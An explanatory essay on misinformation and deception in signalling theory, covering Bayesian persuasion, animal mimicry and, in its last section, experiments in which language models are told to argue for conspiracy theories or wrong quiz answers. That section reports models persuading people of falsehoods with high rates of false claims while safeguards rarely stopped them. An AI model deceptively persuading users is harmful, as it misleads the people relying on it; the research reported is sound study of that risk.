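In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) distinguish two kinds of content. Informational content is the list of each state's probability given the signal. It does not depend on what the receiver does, so it would be the same even if she always chose the worst possible act. Functional content depends on which states explain why senders and receivers keep using the signal.

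In their example, males can send a costly signal to advertise their quality. High-quality males always send it, and low-quality males sometimes do. A female gains 2 by mating with a high-quality male, 0 by mating with a low-quality one, and 1 by declining. At one equilibrium, half the males who signal are low-quality, and females accept half of those who signal.

The signal's informational content is therefore 50% high quality and 50% low quality, which rules out neither and so cannot be false. Females respond to the signal only because some of the males who send it are of high quality, and only matings with those males leave both sides better off than they would be without signals. The functional content is therefore "high quality", which is false when a low-quality male sends the signal. Shea and colleagues call this deception if the female then mates with him, and attempted deception if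 she does not.

Their definition has an awkward result in another of their examples. There are three states but only two signals, so the sender must use one signal for both the first and the second state. The receiver's response earns each player 7 in the first state and 4 in the second. The players could average 4 without any signals, so only the first state counts towards the functional content, and the signal is false whenever the sender uses it in the second state. It seems wrong to say that the sender is telling her partner something false, because the two players have exactly the same interests and are doing as well as they can with two signals.

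Both proposals define a false signal as a departure from some pattern of use that gives the signal its content. Godfrey-Smith makes the same point about a male vervet who gives a false alarm to keep a rival away. The false alarm works only because most alarms are worth heeding, and other vervets would stop responding if false alarms became too common.

For spoken answers, the conventions of a language supply the pattern. "Open" means what it does because of how English speakers in general use it. One dishonest adviser cannot change that, and her lie depends on other people using the word in its usual sense. But if all senders came to use "open" only for closed roads and "closed" only for open ones, the words would identify the state of the road as exactly as before. By Birch's definition, the two words would have swapped meanings, and nobody would be saying anything false.

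### The reliable liar

So what an answer means and how well it correlates with the facts can come apart, and an adviser whose every answer is false is the extreme case. Suppose that the road is equally likely to be open or closed, and that the adviser gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whichever it is. Before asking, the driver faces one bit of uncertainty. After the answer, the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows *e* is the entropy of the error rate,

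H(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂ (1 − *e*).

The adviser's answers therefore carry 1 − H(*e*) bits each, on average. With an error rate of 10%, this comes to 0.53 bits.

The right and wrong answers contribute very different amounts to this average. A right answer raises the probability of the road's actual state from 0.5 to 0.9, which is 0.85 bits by Skyrms's formula. A wrong answer lowers it from 0.5 to 0.1, or −2.32 bits. Nine right answers and one wrong one average 0.53 bits. The source is therefore informative on average, even though one answer in ten leaves the driver much further from the truth than before she asked.

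The formula gives the same value for *e* and 1 − *e*, so an adviser who is wrong nine times in ten gives as much information as one who is right nine times in ten. The table compares a driver who believes every answer with one who knows the error rate and reverses the answer when it is more likely to be wrong than right.

| Error rate | Bits per answer | How often a driver who knows the rate is right | How often a driver who believes every answer is right |
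|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 0.53 | 90% | 90% |
| 30% | 0.12 | 70% | 70% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.53 | 90% | 10% |
| 100% | 1 | 100% | 0% |

As the puzzle of the two guards suggested, an adviser who always lies is as informative as one who never does, but only if the driver knows that the adviser always lies. The least informative adviser is one whose answers have no more connection to the truth than a coin toss. An adviser who wanted to keep the driver ignorant, and who thought the driver might check her record, should therefore mix true and false answers rather than always lie.

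The symmetry between an honest adviser and a liar depends on there being only two possibilities. Suppose that exactly one of four roads is open, each with equal probability. An honest adviser who names the open road provides two bits. If a liar names one of the other three at random, a driver who knows she is lying can rule out only the road she names, so her answer provides log₂ (4/3), or 0.42 bits.

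Scarantino's background data help explain the difference between the two drivers. If the data include the adviser's record of constant lying, her "open" makes it certain that the road is closed, but on the evidence a trusting driver has, the same word makes it probable that the road is open. Skyrms works with actual frequencies, so his measure gives only the first result. It correctly describes what the liar's answers indicate, but someone who used it to predict the trusting driver's behavior would wrongly expect that driver to stay at home.

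Skyrms recognised a version of this problem, in which the signals in a game carry the maximum information but the receiver does the wrong thing every time. He thinks it is natural to say that the sender and receiver have then failed to transmit information, or perhaps that they have transmitted misinformation. When the players share the same interests, transmission is perfect only if the receiver acts as she would if she saw the state herself.

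Martínez proposes using payoffs as well as probabilities to assess communication between a sender and a receiver. One measure is the information that the receiver's acts carry about the state. The other, "distortion", is how far those acts fall short of the best possible payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the driver only wants to set out when the road is open and stay at home when it is closed. If she believes an adviser who always lies, she will make the wrong choice every time. Her acts then carry a full bit of information about the road, as they would if the adviser were honest, but the distortion is 1 instead of 0. If she had no adviser and did the same thing every day, her acts would carry no information, but the distortion would be only 0.5.

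## Can a true answer misinform, and is the dispute only about a word?

A listener who knows that an adviser always lies can learn the truth from false answers. A true answer can also leave its listener with a false belief. In Søe's example, the police ask a bank robber whether he knows where the bank robber is, and he replies, "He is not far away."

The reply is true, but people rarely refer to themselves as "he", so the officer concludes that the robber is someone else. Søe calls this true disinformation, because the robber means to mislead. If the officer then tells a colleague that the robber is not far away, she too will look for someone else. The officer has given her true misinformation, because what he says is true and he misleads her by accident. The robber has also disinformed her through the officer.

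A false statement need not mislead anyone about what matters, as with the woman who blamed her husband for the flat battery. Even a lie can inform, if it happens to be true. Fallis (2015), in *What Is Disinformation?*, imagines someone who wants to mislead the police about where her friend is. She believes he is staying with cousins outside the city, so she tells them that he is hiding in the cemetery. Unknown to her, he has moved to the cemetery, so the police now know where to look even though she lied.

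Fallis therefore defines disinformation as misleading information that has the function of misleading, which doesn't require the information to be false. He calls information misleading if it is likely to create false beliefs, so a message can be disinformation even if its target forms no false belief.

### Søe's dilemma

Floridi counts all true semantic content as information and all misinformation as false. Søe argues that the robber's reply therefore leaves Floridi with two bad options.

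He could deny that a true sentence can misinform, but he would then have to reject most of the philosophical literature on lying and misleading, which holds that people deceive one another with true statements that have false implicatures. Or he could accept that the robber's true reply, "He is not far away", is information. The false reply, "He ran towards the river", would still not be information, although both send the officer after the wrong person. Søe finds this incoherent, because the two replies are equally misleading.

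Floridi might add a condition that information must not mislead. Søe objects that people can also convey truths by saying false things. A driver who asks about the mountain road during a blizzard and is told "Perfect weather for it" learns that she should stay at home, but the reply still would not count as information because it is literally false. The condition would also make information depend on who receives it, which Floridi's definition avoids. For example, the robber's reply would not mislead an officer who had seen his face.

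Floridi (2012), in *Steps Forward in the Philosophy of Information*, answered similar examples from Fallis with an analogy. Someone who measures a steel rail as 20 metres long hasn't failed just because rails vary by a few centimetres. The centimetres matter to an engineer welding joints, but not to a company working out how many rails to buy. Floridi says true disinformation is a matter of centimetres, and that how to use these words is "largely a matter of linguistic conventions".

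By this standard, the importance of the examples depends on the purpose. They may be a detail in a theory of knowledge, but they are central to understanding how advisers steer people, because a careful persuader who wants to avoid being caught in a lie will rely on this kind of answer.

Floridi could reply better by separating what the robber says from what he suggests. The officer receives true content, that the robber is nearby, and false content, that the robber is someone else. The true content is useful to him, since he could close off the street. Floridi can call it information and call the implicature misinformation. *Information Hazards as Activity and Content*, a later account, distinguishes misinformation as content from misinformation as an activity. With that distinction, Floridi could also say that the sentence is information and that the robber misinforms the officer by using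 it.

Either reply seems to save his definition of information. But we can then no longer use his labels to sort whole answers into good and bad ones, so someone who knows that an answer consists of information still doesn't know whether it will mislead. The reply about implicatures also covers only answers that suggest something false. Suppose an adviser who hasn't heard about the rockfall truthfully says that two cars went up the road this morning and that she knows nothing more. She suggests nothing false, but the driver becomes more confident that the road is open.

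### Removing the disputed word

Søe also argues that the dispute over whether information must be true is verbal by Chalmers's test. In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if the parties agree on the relevant facts and differ only over the language for describing them. In one of his examples, from *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael insists that the whale is a fish but accepts what the naturalist Linnaeus said about its lungs and warm blood.

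To test whether a dispute is only about a word, Chalmers bans the word and asks whether the parties still disagree about any part of the original dispute. If the question has the form "What is X?", he gives each side's definition its own name.

Søe begins by replacing "information" with the definitions. Floridi's claim becomes the claim that truthful data must be truthful, and his opponents' claim becomes that representational content need not be true to be representational content. Nobody could deny either. Søe then introduces two terms:

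- Information₁ is well-formed, meaningful and truthful data.
- Information₂ is representational content, whether true or false.

Floridi accepts that Information₂ exists, because he needs a general category that includes both information and misinformation. His opponents accept that some content is true. Both sides agree that Information₁ is part of Information₂ and disagree only about which of the two categories to call "information".

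Some disagreements remain when the word "information" is set aside. Floridi wants true content to replace justification in the definition of knowledge, and a critic could reject that plan. The experiments with rats and tones also bear on a question of fact, whether animals respond to signals that guarantee an event or to signals that only make it more likely. But Chalmers counts a remaining disagreement as part of the original dispute only if settling it would at least partly settle that dispute. Someone could accept Floridi's whole account of knowledge and still call false content information. So Søe's diagnosis seems right for the definitions of semantic information, though not for every argument that uses them.

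It also weakens Søe's own recommendation to define information as truth-neutral so that all misinformation can be a kind of information. The robber's reply is a problem for the claim that only false content misinforms, but Floridi could give up that claim and still reserve the word "information" for truths.

Chalmers suggests that people in such a dispute ask what they want X to do and which concept can do it, rather than what X is. A theory of knowledge needs Information₁, plus a further condition to exclude lucky truths, such as the correct time read from a stopped watch. Explaining why a driver sets out for a closed road requires Information₂. Neither concept shows whether an answer brought the listener closer to the truth, because the robber's sentence counts as information under both.

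The choice of word can still have consequences. Chalmers notes that calling something "torture" or "terrorism" affects people's attitudes to it, whatever distinctions philosophers draw. "Information" has favourable connotations. If someone ranked advisers by how much information they supplied, and counted false content as information, an adviser who told many lies would look helpful.

### When does a signal mislead?

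Skyrms defines a misleading signal as one that lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of any other state.

Suppose three roads cross a mountain, exactly one is open, and each is equally likely to be open. The north road is open, and an adviser truthfully tells a driver that the south road is closed. The driver's probability for the north road rises from 1/3 to 1/2, but so does her probability for the middle road, which is closed, so by Skyrms's definition the adviser has misled her.

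Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, reject this result. (This is Peter Lewis, not the David Lewis who introduced signalling games.) They compare the driver's case to a street performer's game in which a ball is under one of three cups. A player who turns over the third cup and finds nothing learns that the ball is under one of the other two. Her probabilities change exactly as the driver's do, yet it would be odd to say the empty cup misled her.

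They also show that two signals can each be misleading by Skyrms's definition but clearly be an improvement when combined. If the first of three states is the actual one, a signal that moves the probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) raises the probability of the second state, which is false. Another signal that then moves them to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) raises the probability of the third state, which is also false. Together, the two signals raise the probability of the true state and lower the probability of both false ones.

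Fallis and Lewis instead call a signal misleading if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. They do not choose among the several ways to measure accuracy. The logarithmic rule depends only on the probability of the actual state. The Brier rule adds up the squared differences between each state's probability and its truth value, which is 1 for the actual state and 0 for the others, so it also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the false states. The table applies both rules to a driver who starts with a probability of 1/3 for each road.

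| Probabilities afterwards (north, middle, south), with north open | Skyrms | Logarithmic rule | Brier rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | Not misleading | Not misleading | Not misleading |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | Misleading | Not misleading | Not misleading |
| 0.36, 0.64, 0 | Misleading | Not misleading | Misleading |
| 2/9, 7/9, 0 | Misleading | Misleading | Misleading |

The rules give different results for the third row, where the driver is slightly more confident of the truth but much more confident of one falsehood.

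This criterion explains how the bank robber's true reply misleads. Suppose the officer thinks it equally likely that the robber is the man in front of him, someone else nearby, or someone far away. Taken literally, "He is not far away" only rules out the last possibility, as the empty cup did, and makes the officer's beliefs more accurate. But because of the implicature, he might lower his probability for the man in front of him to 0.1 and raise his probability for someone else nearby to 0.9, which would make his beliefs much less accurate than they were at the start by either rule.

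The criterion also has a result that Fallis and Lewis admit is uncomfortable. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signals of another genus, *Photinus*, then eat the males that approach. When the mimicry was new, the signal misled males by making a mate seem much more probable than a predator. Once the mimicry is established, a male can learn from the signal only that one or the other is nearby, and both probabilities rise in the same proportion. He still flies towards the predator, but Fallis and Lewis conclude that the signal no longer misleads or deceives him, although it is sneaky. Some other researchers would still call it deception, because they count preventing someone from becoming better informed as deceptive.

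A sender can also steer a receiver while making his beliefs more accurate. Fallis and Lewis recast one of Skyrms's games with a species whose females are equally likely to be terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic. A male who hears nothing does best to mate in the water. If an amphibious female signals only that she is either terrestrial or amphibious, he does best to choose the beach, which suits both types. She then gains 10, the most she can get, instead of the 2 she would gain if he knew her exact type. He gains 8 instead of 10. Skyrms counts this as deception. Fallis and Lewis think she has only withheld her exact type, though she has changed what he does as much as any lie could.

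### The honest prosecutor

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show how far someone can steer a rational listener without making a false report. In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as often as possible, whether or not defendants are guilty. The judge cares equally about convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent. They both know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

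The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call. The law requires him to report the full outcome. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why.

If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. He can get more convictions with an investigation that has two possible results, "guilty" and "innocent". It always gives "guilty" for a guilty defendant. For an innocent one, it gives "guilty" with probability 3/7 and "innocent" with probability 4/7.

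Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and all 30 get the result "guilty". Of the 70 innocent defendants, 30 also get "guilty" and 40 get "innocent". When the judge sees "innocent", she is certain of innocence and acquits. When she sees "guilty", she assigns guilt a probability of 0.5, because 30 of the 60 defendants with this result are guilty. She is then indifferent between the verdicts and, by assumption, convicts. (If she needed slightly more than even odds, the prosecutor could make the test slightly more accurate and get just under 60 convictions.) So she convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent.

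The prosecutor can't change the judge's average belief, because a rational person's probabilities after a report must average out to her probability before it. Here, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. But he can choose how to distribute those probabilities across defendants. The judge acquits at any probability below 0.5, so he loses no convictions by making her certain that 40 defendants are innocent. This lets him raise her probability of guilt for the other 60 to 0.5, the point at which she convicts.

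The table compares the three investigations. The last column gives the average information the result carries about guilt, calculated as for the adviser's answers about the road.

| Investigation | Defendants convicted | Correct verdicts | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70% | 0 |
| Always reveals the truth | 30% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Prosecutor's choice | 60% | 70% | 0.28 |

The prosecutor's investigation carries less than a third as much information as the fully revealing one but produces twice as many convictions. With it, the judge reaches no more correct verdicts than if she had acquitted everyone. Her beliefs become more accurate on average, but not about the 30 innocent defendants whose result is "guilty". For them, an honest report raises her probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.5, away from the truth. By Fallis and Lewis's criterion, the report misleads her in those cases.

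The prosecutor can influence this judge only because he must report honestly. If he could report whatever he liked, he would say "guilty" every time, and she would ignore him and acquit everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that a sender gains at least as much in their model as in any other form of communication with a rational receiver. They argue that a duty to report honestly is realistic in some settings. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and medical journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling anyone.

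If the judge were less sophisticated and took every "guilty" at face value, the prosecutor could choose a test that always gave that result, report it truthfully, and convict all 100 defendants. The blog post *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"* distinguishes maps that people make to reflect the features of the world that matter for a decision from maps they make to control someone else's decision. This distinction fits both versions of the case.

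*bayesian persuasion*, a post by an economist on the forum LessWrong, connects the model to worries about persuasive AI. The discussion there raises the practical difficulty that, for most real questions, nobody could list all the possible states of the world. Measures of accuracy like the Brier rule also need such a list, though counting convictions does not.

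## Can a signal influence its receiver without carrying information?

The prosecutor could sway a rational judge only because his reports carried some information about guilt. Other receivers may keep responding to a signal after it no longer indicates anything that matters to them. Biologists have argued since the 1970s about whether animal signals work by informing receivers or simply by affecting what they do. Some harmless snakes in North Carolina show how a signal can affect receivers without informing them.

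### Information or influence

According to a widely cited 1974 definition, an animal signal is a trait that natural selection has shaped or maintained because it conveys information to other organisms. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs objected in 1978 that selection favours a signal because of what it does for the sender. An unhealthy male bird, for example, gains nothing by informing females about his health and would do better to copy the calls of healthy males.

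Owren, Rendall and Ryan (2010), in *Redefining animal signaling*, leave information out of their definition of signalling. They say an animal signals when it uses specialised behaviour or bodily features to influence what another individual does. The receiver need not benefit or have evolved any special response.

They complain that biologists cite Shannon's theory, which leaves out meaning, but write as if senders encode content that receivers decode. Nobody has explained how to test whether a call contains encoded content. A shared code would also require sender and receiver to have cooperated at some stage, but their interests often conflict.

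One of their examples is the túngara frog. Males attract females with a whine, and sometimes add a "chuck" that makes the call more attractive. Females of some related species also prefer calls with chucks, even though their own males never produce them. This is probably because one organ in the female's inner ear is most sensitive to the frequencies at which the chuck is loudest. The preference seems to have come first, and male túngara frogs then evolved a sound that exploits it.

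In *The central importance of information in studies of animal communication*, Seyfarth, Cheney and colleagues (2010) defend the older view and treat information as a reduction in the receiver's uncertainty. Their main argument is that receivers evolve too. If responding to a signal did receivers no good on average, selection would favour those that ignored it, and senders would then gain nothing by sending it.

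They also cite experiments in which the sound of a call does not explain the response. Diana monkeys normally give their own leopard alarm call when they hear a leopard growl. They don't if they have already heard another Diana monkey's leopard alarm from the same area, but they do if the earlier call was an eagle alarm. A growl and a leopard alarm sound very different, so the monkeys seem to keep track of which predator is nearby.

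This is good evidence that calls do more than startle or soothe the listener. It is weaker evidence against the definition Owren and colleagues propose, because that definition allows a call to influence listeners through what they have learned. The frogs show that a response can exist before a signal has predicted anything, but not that the response would last if it harmed the females.

### Signals, cues and force

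Scarantino (2013), in *Animal communication as information-mediated influence*, combines the two approaches. Signals evolve because they influence receivers to the sender's advantage, but what makes them signals is that they do this by carrying information, which for him means changing probabilities. Without that condition, he argues, a definition cannot separate signalling from force. Telling a man to jump in a lake is a signal, and pushing him in is not. (Owren and colleagues accept that a blow can be a signal, provided it is specialised for influencing another animal.)

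Scarantino's condition also covers deception. An anglerfish dangles a worm-like lure and eats the fish that approach. Most worm-like objects are worms, so the lure raises the probability that a worm is present, which is why the fish approach it.

Thom Scott-Phillips, who studies the evolution of communication, distinguishes signals from coercion without mentioning information. Cognition and Culture's *'Speaking Our Minds' Book Club* quotes the definition from his 2014 book. An action that causes a reaction is a signal if both were "designed" for those roles, usually by natural selection in animals. The action is a cue if only the reaction was designed for its role, and coercion if only the action was.

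Scarantino's explanation of the lure depends on worms being plentiful. A harder test for his account would be a case where the worms disappeared but fish kept approaching the lure.

### The kingsnakes of the Sandhills

Something like this may have happened in the Sandhills, an area of pine savannah in North Carolina. Eastern coral snakes are highly venomous, and many predators avoid their red, yellow and black rings. Scarlet kingsnakes are harmless but have similar rings, which protect them where coral snakes also live. Biologists call this Batesian mimicry. The Sandhills were the northern limit of the coral snake's range, and nobody has collected one there since 1960.

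Akcali and Pfennig (2014), in *Rapid evolution of mimicry following local model extinction*, found that kingsnakes in the Sandhills came to resemble coral snakes more closely after the coral snakes there died out. The resemblance might be expected to fade, since predators with no coral snakes left to avoid might lose their aversion. The researchers measured how much of the back was red and how much was black in 27 kingsnakes collected there from the 1970s to the 2010s, and compared each with the average of the five coral snakes from the area held in museums. Later kingsnakes were more like coral snakes (p = 0.014), and the year of collection accounted for about 22% of the variation in resemblance. The samples spanned 38 years, twice the longest lifespan of a kingsnake, so the change happened across generations.

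Akcali and Pfennig found no significant change in 23 kingsnakes from the Florida panhandle, where coral snakes are still common. They also found none in 82 Sandhills corn snakes, which have red and black blotches but do not mimic coral snakes. These comparisons make it less likely that a general change in habitat altered the kingsnakes' colours.

The samples are small, however. There were too few kingsnakes from before 1960 to analyse, so the trend may have begun while coral snakes were still present. The Florida sample included only three snakes from the 1980s and 1990s, so it could easily have missed a trend. Akcali and Pfennig also write that coral snakes have "apparently" died out, but that a few may survive.

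The study did not observe any predators. Akcali and Pfennig infer that predators still avoid the most precise mimics, presumably because few predator generations have passed since the coral snakes disappeared. The aversion also does predators little harm, since mistaking a kingsnake for a coral snake means missing a meal, while the opposite mistake could be fatal.

The evidence about predators comes from earlier experiments, including one that Kikuchi and Pfennig (2009) reported in *High-model abundance may permit the gradual evolution of Batesian mimicry*. They left 780 clay snakes in natural areas of Florida and southern North Carolina for about a month, then looked for tooth and beak marks. Some replicas had drab camouflage, some had the kingsnake's rings, and some were halfway between. In North Carolina, predators attacked the halfway replicas more often than the other two kinds combined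 (p = 0.05). In Florida, where coral snakes are common, there was no such difference.

This fits the idea that only precise mimicry protects a snake where coral snakes are scarce. But Kikuchi and Pfennig did not test whether ringed replicas did better than camouflaged ones, and they describe coral snakes in southern North Carolina as rare rather than extinct. So we can only infer that the rings still deter predators in the Sandhills. The inference is reasonable, because it is hard to see why kingsnakes would evolve a closer resemblance if it gave them no protection.

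### What the rings indicate now

*Problems for Predictive Information*, a 2020 paper in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis*, treats it as an observed fact that the rings still deter predators, and uses this against accounts that define information by correlation. Suppose that one in ten snakes in the Sandhills is venomous, because other venomous species remain, but none of the ringed snakes are. The rings then raise the probability that a snake is harmless from 0.9 to 1, which is 0.15 bits in favour of "harmless" by Skyrms's formula. The rings carry no misinformation about venom, since they correctly indicate that a kingsnake is safe to eat, but predators still avoid it.

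Skyrms also recognises information about the act, which is what a signal indicates about the receiver's response. The rings still carry this information, because they predict that predators will keep away. But saying so only restates the effect that needs explaining.

Even without an extinction, the rings would stop raising the probability of venom once ringed snakes were no more likely to be venomous than snakes in general. Akcali and Pfennig report that coral snakes were always rare in the Sandhills and that kingsnakes are common there, so this may have happened well before 1960. Predators could still have benefited from avoiding ringed snakes. If attacking a coral snake harms a predator as much as missing 50 meals, avoiding ringed snakes is worthwhile as long as more than about 2% of them are venomous.

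The mismatch is clearer in the case of the last coral snake in the area. If kingsnakes greatly outnumbered her, her rings made venom less probable and so carried misinformation, even though predators were right to avoid her. The table compares Skyrms's account with two others. For Scott-Phillips's account, the table uses a suggestion from *Problems for Predictive Information* that a signal is deceptive when the response to it cannot do what it evolved to do, which here is to protect the predator from venom.

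| Ringed snake | Skyrms: actual frequencies | Scott-Phillips: designed action and reaction | The predator's own expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kingsnake, when most ringed snakes are venomous | Misinformation about venom | Deceptive signal | Venomous (wrong) |
| Last coral snake, among many kingsnakes | Misinformation about venom | Honest signal | Venomous (right) |
| Kingsnake, after the coral snakes have gone | True information that it is harmless | Deceptive signal | Venomous (wrong) |

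### Three responses

Defenders of the correlation account could keep it by saying that the rings are no longer signals. *Problems for Predictive Information* replies that nothing else about the snakes or their predators has changed, so the only reason to exclude the case is that the theory cannot explain it. Defenders could instead say that the rings now signal "harmless" and that predators misread them. But then the kingsnake would not be deceiving anyone, even though Batesian mimicry is a standard example of deception.

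Defenders might instead count snakes over a larger area or a longer period. Ringed snakes may well have been venomous more often than other snakes across the whole south-eastern United States or over the past thousand years. The paper answers that mimics could come to outnumber coral snakes over the signal's entire history. That is possible, but nobody has shown that kingsnakes have done so. The greater problem is that defenders would have to choose the area and period to match the predators' behaviour, and the correlation could then hardly explain that behaviour.

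The second response replaces objective probabilities with the receiver's own. The rings then carry information about venom because they raise the predator's expectation of venom, though this expectation may be only a disposition to keep away. The paper objects that, if an ancient Greek sailor believes that storms go with Poseidon's anger, a storm would carry information about that anger, even though the sailor supplied all of it himself and none came from the storm. The revised account therefore describes influence rather than the transfer of information.

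That seems a fair objection to calling the result information, but it doesn't count against using the sailor's own probabilities to explain why he turns back to port. The actual frequency of angry gods would not help explain his decision.

Scarantino could make a reply that the paper does not consider. He interprets the probabilities as those that would be rational given the signal and what the receiver knows. Suppose a hiker knows that most ringed snakes in an area used to be venomous, but has not heard that the coral snakes have gone. It is rational for her to expect venom, so the rings carry information about it relative to her knowledge. The storm carries no information about Poseidon, because nothing the sailor knows supports his belief. This reply works better for receivers with out-of-date knowledge than for predators with an inborn aversion, which may know nothing about coral snakes.

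The third response is to give up the claim that every signal carries information of this kind. Under Scott-Phillips's definition, the kingsnakes' rings then count as signals both before and after the extinction, because selection shaped the predators' avoidance in response to coral snakes and the kingsnakes' rings in response to that avoidance.

Signals can also have content that is separate from what they currently indicate. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, derive a signal's content from situations in which sender and receiver have a common interest. "Wolf" therefore keeps its meaning even if false cries become more common than true ones, because the meaning doesn't come from the false cries. Coral snakes and predators both benefit when the predator stays away, so on this proposal the rings would mean that the snake is venomous. But predators no longer encounter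 coral snakes in the Sandhills, so the proposal would have to rely on past encounters or encounters elsewhere.

*Problems for Predictive Information* ends by suggesting that one camp may be explaining the transfer of information and the other the behaviour of animals. If so, the kingsnake example refutes neither. It does show that a theory of information transfer cannot be a complete theory of behaviour.

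### Habits that outlast their causes

A signal's effect depends on how the receiver is disposed to respond. The rat, for example, froze at the bell even when sugar was coming. In the rat's case, the bell still usually came before a shock, but the Sandhills predators' disposition seems to have outlasted the correlation that produced it. A disposition can also come from something other than such a correlation, as the frogs' sensitivity to chucks did.

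Seyfarth and colleagues may still be right about the long run. Kingsnakes also live further north than coral snakes ever did. Predators there do not avoid replicas with the kingsnakes' rings, and the mimicry breaks down. Akcali and Pfennig expect the same to happen eventually in the Sandhills. But the argument that receivers will come to ignore a useless signal does not establish how soon they will, and the kingsnakes have apparently kept their protection for half a century.

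People can learn faster than a population evolves, but only if they find out about their mistakes. Suppose the adviser on the mountain road was right nine times in ten for years, then lost touch with the road crew and began to guess. Her answers now carry no information about the road, but "open" still raises the driver's probability that the road is open from 0.5 to 0.9. Measuring the adviser's current accuracy would not reveal this effect. If the driver hears a false "open", she reaches a barrier and may trust the adviser less. After a false "closed", she stays at home and doesn't find out that the answer was wrong, like a predator that never discovers that the ringed snake was safe to eat.

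## Do false answers from AI systems change minds as much as true ones?

An adviser who has started guessing can keep influencing a driver who never finds out. Researchers have begun to test whether the same is true for people who take advice from AI systems. In most of the experiments, a participant has a short text conversation with a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers choose beforehand which side the model will argue for, so they can compare people who read an argument for something true with people who read an argument for something false.

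Three possible findings are easy to confuse. The first is that false answers from an AI can persuade people, which many experiments have shown. The second is that false answers persuade people as well as true ones do, which only a fair comparison between the two can show. The third is that systems that are better at persuading make more false claims. This could happen even if the false claims persuaded no one, for example if persuasive systems make more claims of every kind.

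### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. To take part, people had to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory, usually for five to ten minutes, and participants rated their belief again. An AI fact-checker with web access classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood.

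The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The difference in size was not significant, and the data would fit anything from a four-point advantage for the false side to a one-point advantage for the true side. The second experiment used the released version of GPT-4o. The safeguards made little difference, since the model still argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to.

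The table shows the average change in belief. The last column gives the share of supporting claims that the fact-checker rated as false when the model argued for the conspiracy.

| Model | Arguing against | Arguing for | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | −12.1 | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, with instructions to use only true claims | −11.0 | +4.6 | 5.9% |
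| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 | 82.1% |

In the first experiment, the true side produced more large shifts in belief than the false side, a difference the averages don't show. Of the people who heard arguments against their theory, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. The false side made many people slightly more inclined to believe, while the true side led a smaller number to give up most of their belief.

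Everyone in the four experiments had a persuasive conversation, so some of the change might have come from answering the same question twice. That is unlikely to explain much of it. In an experiment from *Just the Facts* (2026), belief fell by 14.6 points among people who heard an AI argue against their theory and by 1.4 points in a control group. But those participants began as firm believers, with an average rating of about 81.

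Participants in the first experiment also rated the model that misled them more highly. They gave it 6.2 out of 10 for how much it told them that they hadn't heard before, against 5.1 for the model that argued against the theory. They also rated its arguments as stronger, and their trust in AI rose slightly more. Costello and colleagues suggest that the misleading model's claims may have seemed more informative because they were less expected. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure also assigns more information to less probable claims.

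### Belief and public statements

False answers changed what people said they would do much less than true ones did. In the fourth experiment, 1,272 participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. When the models argued against the theory, the share of participants who would probably post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would probably post against it rose by 22. When Claude and Grok argued for the theory, the share who would probably post in support rose by about nine points, which was not quite significant for either model. Gemini produced no significant change.

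This difference appeared even among participants whose beliefs had not moved in the direction of the model's arguments. Costello and colleagues think people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. Nobody published anything, so the results concern only intentions. But they suggest that true and false answers can influence beliefs equally while affecting behaviour quite differently.

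### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used quiz questions, most of which had checkable answers. Of their 1,242 participants, 888 took a ten-question quiz with two options per question and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone, and others chatted with a human persuader or with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer.

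Quiz takers chose the answer that Claude recommended 89% of the time when it was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. This gap exaggerates how much more the true answers changed minds. People who took the quiz alone were right 70% of the time, so many of those who chose the correct answer with Claude's advice would have chosen it anyway.

Comparing accuracy with the solo group removes this problem. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for wrong ones. The drop was larger, but accuracy could also fall further (by up to 70 points) than it could rise (by at most 30). Odds account for this better. Quiz takers gave about 2.4 right answers for every wrong one when alone, 4.7 with truthful advice, and 1.2 with deceptive advice. Truthful advice therefore roughly doubled the odds of a right answer and deceptive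 advice roughly halved them, so the two effects were close to equal in size.

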